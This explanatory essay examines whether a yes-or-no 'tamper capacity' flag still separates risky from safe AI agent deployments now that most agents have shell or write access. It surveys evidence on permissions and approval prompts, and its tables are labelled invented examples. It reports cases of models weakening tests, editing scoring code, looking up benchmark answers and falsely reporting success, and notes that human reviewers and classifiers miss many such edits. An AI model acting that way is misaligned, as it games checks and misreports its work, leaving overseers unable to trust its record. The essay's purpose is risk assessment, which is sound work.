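# How well a tamper-capacity flag separates risky AI deployments once most agents can tamper

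## What the tamper flag records and how a risk flag is judged

A tamper flag is a yes-or-no mark in the risk assessment of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. It records whether the agent has tamper capacity, the technical ability to alter the logs, tests or monitors that people use to check its work. Checklists for AI deception may include the flag because an agent that can rewrite the record of its actions can also hide them. The flag is also easy to fill in, because the answer follows from the agent's permissions and assessors don't need to study its behaviour. But most coding agents can now run commands and change files, so nearly all of them qualify, and the flag does little to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones.

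That difficulty is with the flag, and it doesn't settle whether tamper capacity is dangerous. Tamper capacity may well raise the risk of deception in any agent that has it. But whether the flag helps an assessor tell risky agents from safe ones depends on how often it appears in each group.

### Agents and their access

Each assessment covers one deployment, meaning one agent in one setting, with its tools, permissions and oversight. "Agent" has no settled definition. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a short one from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tool is a program that takes a defined set of inputs, for example to write a file, search the web or send an e-mail. The model picks a tool,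 the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the software reaches its step limit.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent of this kind. When a developer tells it to fix failing tests (small programs that check whether another program does what it should), Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. It works in the developer's terminal and can run any command the developer could. This ability to run operating-system commands is called shell access. Write access is the ability to change or delete files, records or settings, not just read them. Shell access normally includes write access, since ordinary commands create, move and delete files. An agent can also have write access without a shell, for instance to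 a customer database.

Enterprise agents mostly take that second route. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products and classes 13 of them as enterprise workflow agents, which automate business tasks in areas such as sales, support and personnel. Eight of the 13 act through connectors to customer-management software and by updating records. Six can start on a trigger such as a new e-mail or a database change, with no person involved while the task runs. Connectors depend on credentials, the passwords and keys that identify an account to a service and determine what the account may do. An agent with an administrator's credentials can therefore do what the administrator can. The index includes only products that can choose tools and have write access to a computer, so a system that can only read hardly counts as an agent by its criteria.

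Developers grant this access so that the agent can do its job, but the same permissions often let it change the evidence about that job. Tests usually sit in the same project as the code they check, so an agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests too. If it is told to fix failing tests, it might correct the program or weaken the tests. A log is a running record of what the agent did. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the machine where it runs, and a program with the user's permissions can ordinarily change that file. A monitor is a person or program that watches the agent and raises an alarm. If it is a program, its settings are in a file or on an administrator's page, where anyone with the right permissions can change them. In office work, the record of the agent's work may itself be the evidence. For example, an agent that closes support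 tickets also produces the figures on how many it has closed.

If deployers keep all the logs, tests and monitors on systems that the agent cannot write to, the deployment does not carry the flag. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a principle of auditability, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. It calls for deployers to protect their logs and make them tamper-evident, so that an alteration leaves a trace.

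Many products also have an approval step before an agent makes a change. Anthropic's published permission rules for Claude Code require approval for shell commands and file changes but not for reading files. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) makes the same distinction for one company's in-house agent, on the ground that reading cannot modify anything and confirming every read would slow the work too much. Neither product always requires a person's approval, however. Zup's agent has an autonomous mode, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable, reviews most actions in the user's place. An assessor with only a yes-or-no flag may have to mark an agent whose every edit a person approves the same as one whose edits nobody reads.

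### Four conditions, and the half of the question that the flag omits

A checklist for deception risk can rest on conditions that an assessor can look for before an agent has done anything wrong. Four candidates are:

- Goal conflict: the agent has a goal or an instruction that pulls against what its operator wants.
- Private information: the agent has relevant information that the people relying on it lack.
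- Tamper capacity: the agent can alter the logs, tests or monitors by which those people check its work.
- Evaluation awareness: the agent can tell, or suspects, that its current task is a test.

Published frameworks classify risk factors differently. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,532 paired test cases, draws on theories of human fraud and uses the categories pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. Its "conflict" is close to goal conflict. Its "opportunity" is broader than tamper capacity because it covers any gap in checking, such as a system that checks only whether the attachments are complete and relies on the agent's own account for the rest.

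Honest agents can also meet conditions on the list other than tamper capacity. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) treats private information as common to all deception, because the sender of a misleading message must know something that the receiver does not. But an agent that has read a thousand files for a user who has read none also has private information, even when it reports everything faithfully. Evaluation awareness may be becoming more common too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. How this awareness relates to deception is uncertain. In *Trilemma* (2026), a simulation in which agents act for employees with private wishes, agents deceived at a similar rate whether or not they voiced a suspicion that they were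 in a test.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation, deception and self-preserving behaviour. An assessor can record those only after the agent has started to misbehave, but can check for a condition such as write access on the first day.

Although the flag is visible early, it records only whether the agent could alter the evidence. It does not measure propensity, which is how readily an agent tampers or deceives when it is able to. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separates capability from propensity in its tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals at odds with the user's. It measures propensity by whether an agent schemes unprompted, and capability by whether it can carry out a scheme when instructed. Of the factors varied, a long-term goal beyond the immediate task raised propensity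 the most. The size of that effect should be discounted somewhat, because the study kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given both such a goal and a hint.

Agents with the same access can behave very differently. In Xu and colleagues' coding tasks, nine models worked with the same kind of tools in isolated workspaces. When the task included a pressure or temptation to deceive, the share of deceptive runs ranged from 10.65% for GLM 5.3-Flash to 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.

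*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, concludes that capability without propensity is still a risk but one of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This argument is persuasive to the extent that anyone can establish full compliance. Permissions are much easier to inspect than compliance, so a checklist may cover them first.

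### What counts as a risky deployment

To judge a flag, we need an outcome to compare it with. Here, a deployment counts as risky if its agent hides or falsifies evidence about its work during a set period. The period must be the same length for every deployment, because a longer one gives the agent more chances to do so. All other deployments count as safe for this purpose, even if their agents do serious damage openly.

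The definition excludes honest error. The United Nations University, presenting a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes AI deception as misleading people or other systems about what an AI system knows, intends or can do. It separates deception from ordinary mistakes and from hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. This distinction is harder to apply to real cases, and researchers differ on how much purpose they require. Xu and colleagues look for goal-directed behaviour together with a mismatch between what the agent expresses and either the information it had or the actual state of its environment. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, do not require intention. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the system's own, and if the receiver's reasonable response to that belief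 benefits or could benefit the system. In case studies of misbehaving models, Anthropic asks whether a model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict with its operator and proceeded anyway.

An assessor who judges risk by effects doesn't need to reconstruct what the model understood, and so will probably class more deployments as risky than one who requires evidence of understanding. The two could therefore get different base rates (the share of all deployments that are risky) from the same records.

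Tampering, cheating on tests and lying in a report often occur together, but each can occur alone. Tampering changes the evidence, as when an agent deletes log entries or switches off a monitor. Cheating means passing a test in a way its designer did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model intended. Some of the cases NIST collects involve tampering. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Other cases involve no changes to files. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found models looking up benchmark answers online, and users of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a project's history for information about its later state.

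Lying takes the least access. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a tool returns a message that a file does not exist, but the agent tells the user that the download succeeded. The tool's message stays intact, so anyone who checks it can see the error.

Not all tampering makes a deployment risky. An agent that weakens a test and admits it in its report has altered the evidence but hidden nothing. An agent that cannot change any files can still falsify evidence about its work by lying about its results. Some deployments without tamper capacity will therefore turn out to be risky, and the tamper flag will miss them.

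### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, an assessor follows 10,000 deployments for a year, and 100 of them turn out to be risky, a base rate of 1%. The tamper flag is on for 2,000 deployments, a flag prevalence of 20%, and 90 of those are risky. That leaves 10 risky deployments without the flag, 1,910 flagged deployments that are not risky, and 7,990 that are neither flagged nor risky.

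| | Risky | Safe | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the flag | 90 | 1,910 | 2,000 |
| Without the flag | 10 | 7,990 | 8,000 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of risky deployments that carry the flag, here 90 / 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe deployments that carry it, 1,910 / 9,900, or 19.3%. Medical statisticians more often quote the specificity, which here is the share of safe deployments that don't carry the flag, 80.7%.

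The positive likelihood ratio divides sensitivity by the false-positive rate:

(90 / 100) / (1,910 / 9,900) = 4.66

A risky deployment is thus 4.66 times as likely as a safe one to carry the flag. The negative likelihood ratio makes the same comparison for the flag's absence. It divides the share of risky deployments without the flag by the share of safe ones without it:

(10 / 100) / (7,990 / 9,900) = 0.124

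If both ratios were 1, the flag would have no discriminating power because it would be equally common among risky and safe deployments.

Likelihood ratios act on odds. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence*, a Royal Statistical Society report on suspected killings by medical staff, give the rule, known as Bayes' rule: the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Before the assessor looks at the flag, the odds of risk are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. For a deployment with the flag they become

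(1 / 99) × 4.66 = 0.0471

or about 1 to 21. Odds of 0.0471 correspond to a probability of 0.0471 / 1.0471, which is 4.5%, and the table's first row gives the same figure directly as 90 / 2,000. Without the flag the risk is 10 / 8,000, or 0.125%.

This flag is useful. Deployments with it are 36 times as likely to be risky as those without it. An assessor with time to inspect 2,000 deployments would find 90 of the 100 risky ones by inspecting those with the flag, compared with about 20 by picking at random. The other 1,910 flagged deployments would not be risky.

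Most of those wasted inspections happen because risky deployments are rare, and even a much better test would not eliminate them. Green and colleagues describe a medical test that also has a sensitivity of 90% but gives a false positive for only 1 healthy person in 100, so its positive likelihood ratio is 90. If the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being ill. The invented tamper flag has a lower ratio, 4.66, only because its false-positive rate is higher, and that rate rises as more safe agents gain write access.

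The share of correct marks would be a poor substitute for these measures. Green and colleagues call it meaningless to speak of a test's "accuracy", because the proportion of right answers depends on how common the disease is. The tamper flag in the example classifies 8,080 of 10,000 deployments correctly. An assessor who flagged none would classify 9,900 correctly but miss every risky one.

A positive likelihood ratio of 4.66 would not prove that tamper capacity causes deception. Companies may give write access mainly to agents with long and difficult tasks, which offer more failures to conceal. Task difficulty would then be a confounder, a third factor that accounts for part of the ratio.

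Sorting deployments into risky and safe needs equal care. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital where deaths double for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. Unbiased investigators would class 10% of the deaths as suspicious both before and after the nurse arrived. Investigators who know the nurse is under suspicion class 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones as suspicious, so suspicious deaths appear to rise sixfold instead of twofold, although the nurse is innocent. Assessors who search flagged deployments harder for signs of deception would inflate the flag's sensitivity in the same way. The remedy is for people to decide which deployments were risky without knowing which were flagged.

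## How many deployed agents now carry the flag

The invented table put the flag on 20% of deployments. Among real coding agents the share is close to 100%, and across all agents it is probably more than half, but nobody seems to have counted deployment by deployment. Researchers and companies have instead counted products, downloadable tools, settings files, users, sessions, single actions and whole organisations. Percentages from these different counts aren't directly comparable. For example, a survey of organisations would count a company as a "yes" if one of its agents had write access and the other fifty didn't, even though that is only 2% of its deployments.

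### Coding agents

Coding agents usually come with shell access. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the July 2026 source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They studied the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and decides which actions need permission. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a shell. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Codex has far more controls: policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a command can reach.

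A sandbox often doesn't remove the flag. It may block access to logs elsewhere on the machine, but it has to let the agent edit the project folder, which usually contains the tests. An agent has tamper capacity if it can alter any one of the logs, tests or monitors, so nearly every agent that edits a project containing its own tests has it.

The 2025 AI Agent Index can't show how common the flag is among deployed agents, because Staufer and colleagues included only products with write access, so all 30 had it as of 31 December 2025. Under a narrower definition that counts only products that work through file edits and terminal commands, the share falls to four of the 30 (13%). That share understates shell access in general, since the index leaves out products that can only write code.

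The most detailed figures on use come from a vendor describing its own product. In spring 2026, Claude Code still asked its user before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could waive these prompts for a given kind of command by adding an allow-rule to a settings file. They could also click "don't ask again", or start a session in bypass mode, which skips all the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, gives figures for these choices, with the settings counted as of June. The first row below follows from the product's design, and the others are Anthropic's counts.

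| What would put the flag on | Share | Unit |
|---|---:|---|
| The agent has a shell tool | close to 100% | Users |
| The user has at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| The user has made a shell allow-rule | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| The user has a rule allowing an interpreter | 43% | Active command-line users |
| The session starts in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |
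| The user allows any shell command | 5% | Active command-line users |

So for a single product at about the same time, the flag's prevalence could be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%. Only the first row covers what the agent can do, while the others cover how far users let it act without asking them. Even an agent whose user has made no rules can run a command once the user clicks "yes".

An interpreter is a program, such as Python, that runs other programs. If a rule allows Python with any instructions, the agent can write a short script that deletes a log and run it without asking permission, so Anthropic considers these interpreter rules essentially the same as allowing everything. Anthropic's wording doesn't make entirely clear whether the 43% and the 5% are shares of all active users, as in the table, or only of those with an allow-rule. The share of users who had let the agent do almost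 anything without asking is 48% on the first reading and about 24% on the second.

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks and at that pace would have passed 70% by early December. But from 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. When the August change took effect, customers on the Enterprise plan and developers using the programming interface still had to opt in. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, so an assessor counting rules today would learn much less about how closely anyone checks the agent.

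The only sizeable outside count also comes from a vendor, the security company UpGuard (2026). In January it published an analysis of 18,470 Claude Code settings files collected from public code repositories on GitHub. Rules allowed Python in 14.5% of the files, Node.js (a JavaScript interpreter) in 14.4%, and a shell directly in 2.6%. The agent could delete files without asking in 22.2%, and 29% allowed "find", a file-search command that can also launch any other command. An assessor who looked only for explicit shell rules would therefore flag 2.6% of the files, but counting "find" as well would raise that to at least 29%.

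These files are an unusual sample because developers normally keep them out of shared repositories. The people who published theirs may be less careful than most, and a developer with several projects can appear several times. UpGuard's most useful figure for tamper capacity is probably that only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything, because such a rule can take an ability away, while a missing allow-rule only means the agent has to ask. Permissions are even rarer in shared project files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) studied 10,008 public repositories with agent configuration files and found that under 1% declared any permissions. That result rests on only 31 confirmed matches, and the researchers call it indicative.

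### Office agents and the tools they load

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines the wider population of agents through 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP is the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an e-mail. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months.

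"Use" here means downloads. Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs that package the tools, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the server. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool in the package, so a server with one popular reading tool and nine rarely used action tools adds mostly to the action share. Stein cautions that the data may mainly show what developers are trying out. The action share is only 36% when counted by tools published instead of downloads.

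Even a perfect count of tools would not show how many agents carry the flag. An agent with nine reading tools and one that edits files has an action share of 10%, but it still has write access. Grouping the tools by server raises the figure, since 11,174 of the 19,388 servers (58%) include at least one action tool. If an agent loaded three servers at random, the chance that at least one had an action tool would be about 92%, but agents don't load servers at random. Stein's category of action tools is also too broad for the flag, because it includes tools that log in to a website or make a phone call, which don't alter a record of the agent's work.

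Reco, which sells AI security products, examined 500 MCP servers and found that half could run shell commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*. More than eight in ten could read or write local files, but applying the flag requires separate counts for reading and writing.

For its *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026; copy hosted by the security vendor Netskope), Cybersecurity Insiders asked 1,253 cybersecurity professionals which internal systems their AI tools or agents could write to. They named collaboration software (53%), e-mail (40%), customer-data platforms (27%), code repositories (25%), cloud infrastructure (13%) and identity providers (8%). Another 29% gave their AI tools read-only access, which leaves 71% with write access to at least one system.

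Some of these systems matter more for tampering than others. Code repositories usually contain the tests for the code. Customer-data platforms may contain the figures a company uses to judge a sales or support agent. Identity providers, the services that control who may log in to what, are the least common answer and possibly the most serious, because an agent that can write to one could create an account with access to the other systems. An agent that can only send e-mail or edit a shared document may be unable to alter any record of its own work.

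A rough estimate for all agents has to combine units that don't really match. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool) that Anthropic sampled from its public programming interface for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Suppose, then, that half of all deployments are coding agents and that all of those carry the flag. For the other half, take the 27% with write access to customer data as a low figure and the 71% with any write access as a high one:

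low: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 27% = 63.5%

high: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 71% = 85.5%

Both figures may be too high. Coding agents make many tool calls per task, so they probably make up less than half of deployments, and an organisation can answer "yes" if just one of its agents has write access. If only 30% of deployments were coding agents, the low figure would drop to 49%. However, action tools have spread since these surveys, which would raise the figures. Under broader definitions, nearly all agents carry the flag, whatever the share of coding agents. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reports that 98 of 100 agent products combine private data, untrusted content and the ability to run tools.

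### Whether an approval step removes tamper capacity

All these estimates count an agent as able to tamper even if a person has to approve each of its edits. One could reasonably object that an agent can't in practice weaken a test if the person who must approve the change would refuse, but this assumes that people read what they approve.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, which suggests that they object when they stop to read.

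Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded who approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through 6 that testers had refused.

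The testers had little at stake, since neither the code nor the project was theirs, and developers may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic also published the result in support of its new default. Even so, the experiment may overstate how well human reviewers catch tampering. The planted commands were plainly dangerous. Reviewers would probably catch fewer weakened tests, because a looser comparison or a single skipped case can look like routine maintenance.

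The classifier may do no better with such edits. Anthropic aims it at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and a change to a test file inside the project is normally none of these. So the 89% figure is a poor guide to how often the classifier would stop an agent from tampering with tests.

In the sample of 998,481 real-world tool calls that Anthropic published in February 2026, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the company treats the figures for human oversight as upper bounds.

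The February study and the experiment are consistent because the 80% figure counts safeguards that appear to exist, while the 13.6% figure measures how well one kind of safeguard works. The February data also show less human oversight of harder work. A person had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where an agent has more chances to fail and so more to hide. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That kind of supervision depends more on the agent keeping an accurate record of its work.

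An approval step makes tampering less likely to succeed but seldom removes the agent's ability to tamper. A deployment should lose the flag only if a reviewer sees every change to the logs, tests and monitors before it takes effect, and reliably rejects the bad ones. The available evidence gives little reason to assume that an ordinary permission prompt ensures this.

### Access to the records themselves

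These figures count shells, files, tools and permission prompts, not write access to the records that people use for oversight. A coding agent with a shell might be unable to change its logs because they are stored on a server it can't access, while an office agent might have no shell but use an account that can delete its own history.

The evidence on the records is patchy. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar general-purpose agents, which run in environments that the user controls, and found that all four enforce their file access rules at the same privilege level they use to process input. If such an agent keeps its logs on the same machine, the rule protecting them may have no higher privileges than the agent itself. Neelou and colleagues describe agents that run cloud systems as having privileged read and write access to live systems and to telemetry pipelines, which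 carry logs and measurements to the engineers in charge.

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that half said their organisations used agents for security or monitoring, and 35% had agents active in development pipelines, the automated systems that test and release code. Such agents work very close to the evidence, though the published answers don't show whether they could change it. For high-impact actions, 39% of respondents said they relied only on logging and monitoring after the event, so they would have little else to go on if a log were altered. Even an intact log may not be enough, because 68% of respondents could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot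 Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

If the flag is read literally, poor oversight can turn part of it to "no", because an agent that nobody monitors has no monitor to tamper with. Staufer and colleagues found no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit, for 12 of the 30 products in their index. An assessor should record a missing monitor separately and not count it as a "no".

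A direct survey would have to sample deployments, not organisations or tools, and ask about each one:

- Where are the agent's logs, the tests of its work and the settings of any monitor?
- Can the agent's account change or delete them, either directly or by first giving itself more access?
- Does a second copy exist that the agent cannot reach?
- Who sees a change before it takes effect, and does the change leave a trace?

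No published survey seems to cover these questions. The closest, from Cybersecurity Insiders, covers write access system by system, but it omits log stores, test suites and monitors, and it counts organisations rather than agents. Adding one answer option for the omitted systems to the next edition would give at least a first estimate.

Self-reported answers would still need checking. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the vendor Cequence, in which 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make that true. It would be more reliable to log in with the agent's own credentials and try to change a dummy log entry, a dummy test and a monitor's settings.

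## What happens to the likelihood ratio as the flag spreads

In the invented example of 10,000 deployments, 20% had the tamper flag, and risky deployments were 4.66 times as likely to have it as safe ones. Real agents have the flag far more often. As the flag spreads, this likelihood ratio falls towards 1, even if tamper capacity remains just as dangerous. This follows from arithmetic and can be shown without data on how agents behave.

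### Rare outcomes and common flags

People often confuse two problems with flags. If the outcome is rare, most flagged cases are harmless, even when the flag is a good one. The other problem is that a flag much more common than the outcome hardly changes the assessor's estimate.

The medical test in Green and colleagues' example had the first problem, and detectors of AI-written essays can have it too. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, which gives it a positive likelihood ratio of 19. Its flags are right 95% of the time if AI writes half the essays, but only 16% of the time if AI writes 1% of them.

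Even then the detector is informative, because a flag raises the teacher's estimate that an essay is AI-written from 1% to 16%. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, an essay flagged by both would have a 78% chance of being AI-written.

A second check helps much less when nearly every deployment carries the tamper flag. If 95% carry it, the assessor has to run the second check on 95% of deployments, so the flag saves almost no work. A flag this common can be correct most of the time and still add almost no information. If 60% of deployments were risky and 99% carried the flag, about 60% of the flags would be correct, but the assessor would estimate about the same risk without the flag.

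### The ceiling on what a common flag can add

Let R be the average risk across all deployments and p the flag prevalence. The risk among flagged deployments is the share of all deployments that are both flagged and risky, divided by p. That share can't be larger than R, because every deployment that is both flagged and risky is one of the risky ones. So:

risk with the flag ≤ R / p

Seeing the flag can therefore multiply the estimated risk by at most 1/p, where p is the flag's prevalence. That limit is 5 at 20% prevalence, 2 at 50%, 1.25 at 80%, 1.05 at 95% and 1.01 at 99%.

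A flag reaches this ceiling only if every risky deployment carries it. Otherwise, the risk increases by a factor of the sensitivity divided by p. In the invented example, this factor is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, which matches the rise from an average risk of 1% to 4.5% with the flag.

A stronger link between the flag and the outcome doesn't raise the ceiling. Downey's *Smoking Causes Cancer* uses US figures from a time when about 20% of the population smoked and smokers had about 25 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The lifetime risk was about 25% for smokers, 1% for non-smokers and 6% on average. Learning that someone smoked raised the estimate of their risk from 6% to 25%, a little more than 4-fold. Even with a relative risk of 1,000, the increase would have been less than 5-fold.

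Likelihood ratios act on odds, so the positive likelihood ratio has a slightly different limit. At most R of all deployments can be both flagged and risky, which leaves at least p − R that are flagged and safe. The false-positive rate is then at least (p − R) / (1 − R). Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so whenever p is larger than R:

positive likelihood ratio ≤ (1 − R) / (p − R)

With an average risk of 1%, this limit is 5.21 at 20% prevalence and 1.05 at 95%.

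By the same formula, a common flag can discriminate well only when the outcome is nearly as common as the flag. In Schnell's class where AI writes half the essays, the detector flags half the essays and keeps its likelihood ratio of 19. *Predictive genetic testing for the identification of high-risk groups* (Mihaescu, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2011) reports the same dependence in simulated genetic risk scores for 10,000 people. When the high-risk group was larger than the number of people who would fall ill, the scores caught most of the future patients, but most of the high-risk group stayed healthy. Sensitivity and the share of flags that were correct were equal only when the two groups were the same size. A tamper flag at 95% prevalence could have a likelihood ratio of even 2 only if at least 90% of all deployments were risky.

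Assessors can also push the flag towards covering every deployment by checking more records, even if no agent gains access, because one record that the agent can alter is enough to trigger it. Suppose the agent can alter each record in 40% of deployments, independently of the others. An assessor who checks three records will then flag 78% of deployments, and one who checks six will flag 95%. In practice, one shell can open many files at once, so access to different records is correlated and the flag would spread more slowly.

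*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how abruptly such rules can fail. In its example, a system tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, each with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. In a city of a million innocent people, it flags about 226. By the same formula, a system tracking 2,000 attributes with the same threshold would flag more than 80,000.

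### The invented example at higher prevalence

Suppose companies give tamper capacity to more of the 10,000 deployments, while the risk stays at 4.5% for those with the flag and 0.125% for those without it. An agent that gains tamper capacity then becomes as risky, on average, as the agents that already had it. If 95% of deployments have the flag, 427.5 of the 9,500 flagged deployments and 0.6 of the 500 unflagged ones are risky, for a total of about 428, compared with 100 at the start.

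The sensitivity is then 427.5 / 428.1, or 99.9%. Of the 9,571.9 safe deployments, 9,072.5 carry the flag, a false-positive rate of 94.8%. The positive likelihood ratio is 1.05. The same steps give the other rows:

| Flag prevalence | Risky deployments | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio | Area under the curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
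| 20% | 100 | 90.0% | 19.3% | 4.66 | 0.124 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 231 | 97.3% | 48.9% | 1.99 | 0.053 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 363 | 99.3% | 79.3% | 1.25 | 0.033 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 428 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 446 | 99.97% | 99.0% | 1.01 | 0.027 | 0.51 |

Most of the drop in the likelihood ratio comes early. The ratio falls from 4.66 to 1.99 by 50% prevalence, so the flag is weak well before prevalence nears 100%.

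Bayes' rule explains why the likelihood ratio falls. The ratio is the odds that a flagged deployment is risky divided by the odds before the assessor looks at the flag. The odds for a flagged deployment are about 1 to 21 in every row, but the odds before looking rise from 1 to 99 at 20% prevalence to about 1 to 22 at 95%, where the ratio is close to 1.

An assessor who checks only how often flagged deployments turn out to be risky could easily miss this change, because the rate is 4.5% whether 20% or 95% of deployments carry the flag. The loss shows up only when inspecting flagged deployments is compared with inspecting random ones. In 2,000 inspections of flagged deployments, the assessor would find about 90 risky ones at either prevalence. In 2,000 random inspections, they would find 20 at 20% prevalence and 86 at 95%, so the flag's benefit falls from 70 extra finds to 4.

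The last column of the table gives a common summary of discriminating power. The curve in its name, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A yes-or-no flag has only one threshold, so its curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a single point. The area has a simple meaning: pick one risky and one safe deployment at random, and it is the chance that the risky one ranks higher, with a tie counting as half. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the risky deployment alone has the flag in s(1 − f) of the pairs. The two tie in sf + (1 − s)(1 − f) of them. Adding the first amount to half of the second gives:

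area under the curve = (1 + s − f) / 2

A perfect flag scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The tamper flag's score falls from 0.85 at 20% prevalence to 0.53 at 95%. The flag rarely puts a pair in the wrong order even at the higher prevalence, but the share of tied pairs rises from 25% to about 95%. In nearly all of those ties, both deployments carry the flag.

Better analysis of the same flag can't restore the accuracy lost as the flag spreads. Schnell sets out a standard result of decision theory that puts a lower limit on the error rate of any classifier using a given observation. For an equal mix of risky and safe deployments, the limit for a yes-or-no flag is (1 − s + f) / 2, where s is the share of risky deployments flagged and f is the share of safe deployments flagged. The limit is 14.6% at 20% prevalence and 47.5% at 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. An assessor can do better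 only by observing something else about the deployment.

### The odds ratio and the flag's absence

One measure doesn't change at all as the flag spreads. The odds ratio divides the odds of risk with the flag by the odds of risk without it, which here is 0.0471 / 0.00125, or 37.6. It also equals the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one:

at 20% prevalence: 4.665 / 0.1239 = 37.6

at 95% prevalence: 1.0535 / 0.02798 = 37.6

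Only the two risks enter the odds ratio, and the example holds both of them fixed, so prevalence has no effect on it.

Because the odds ratio is constant, the negative likelihood ratio must fall with the positive one, from 0.124 to 0.028, so the absence of the flag becomes better evidence of safety. A deployment without the flag has an eighth of the average risk at 20% prevalence and about one thirty-fourth at 95%. But at 95%, only 500 of the 10,000 deployments lack the flag. An assessor could exempt all 500 from inspection and expect to miss 0.6 risky deployments. At 20% prevalence, the same policy would exempt 8,000 and miss 10.

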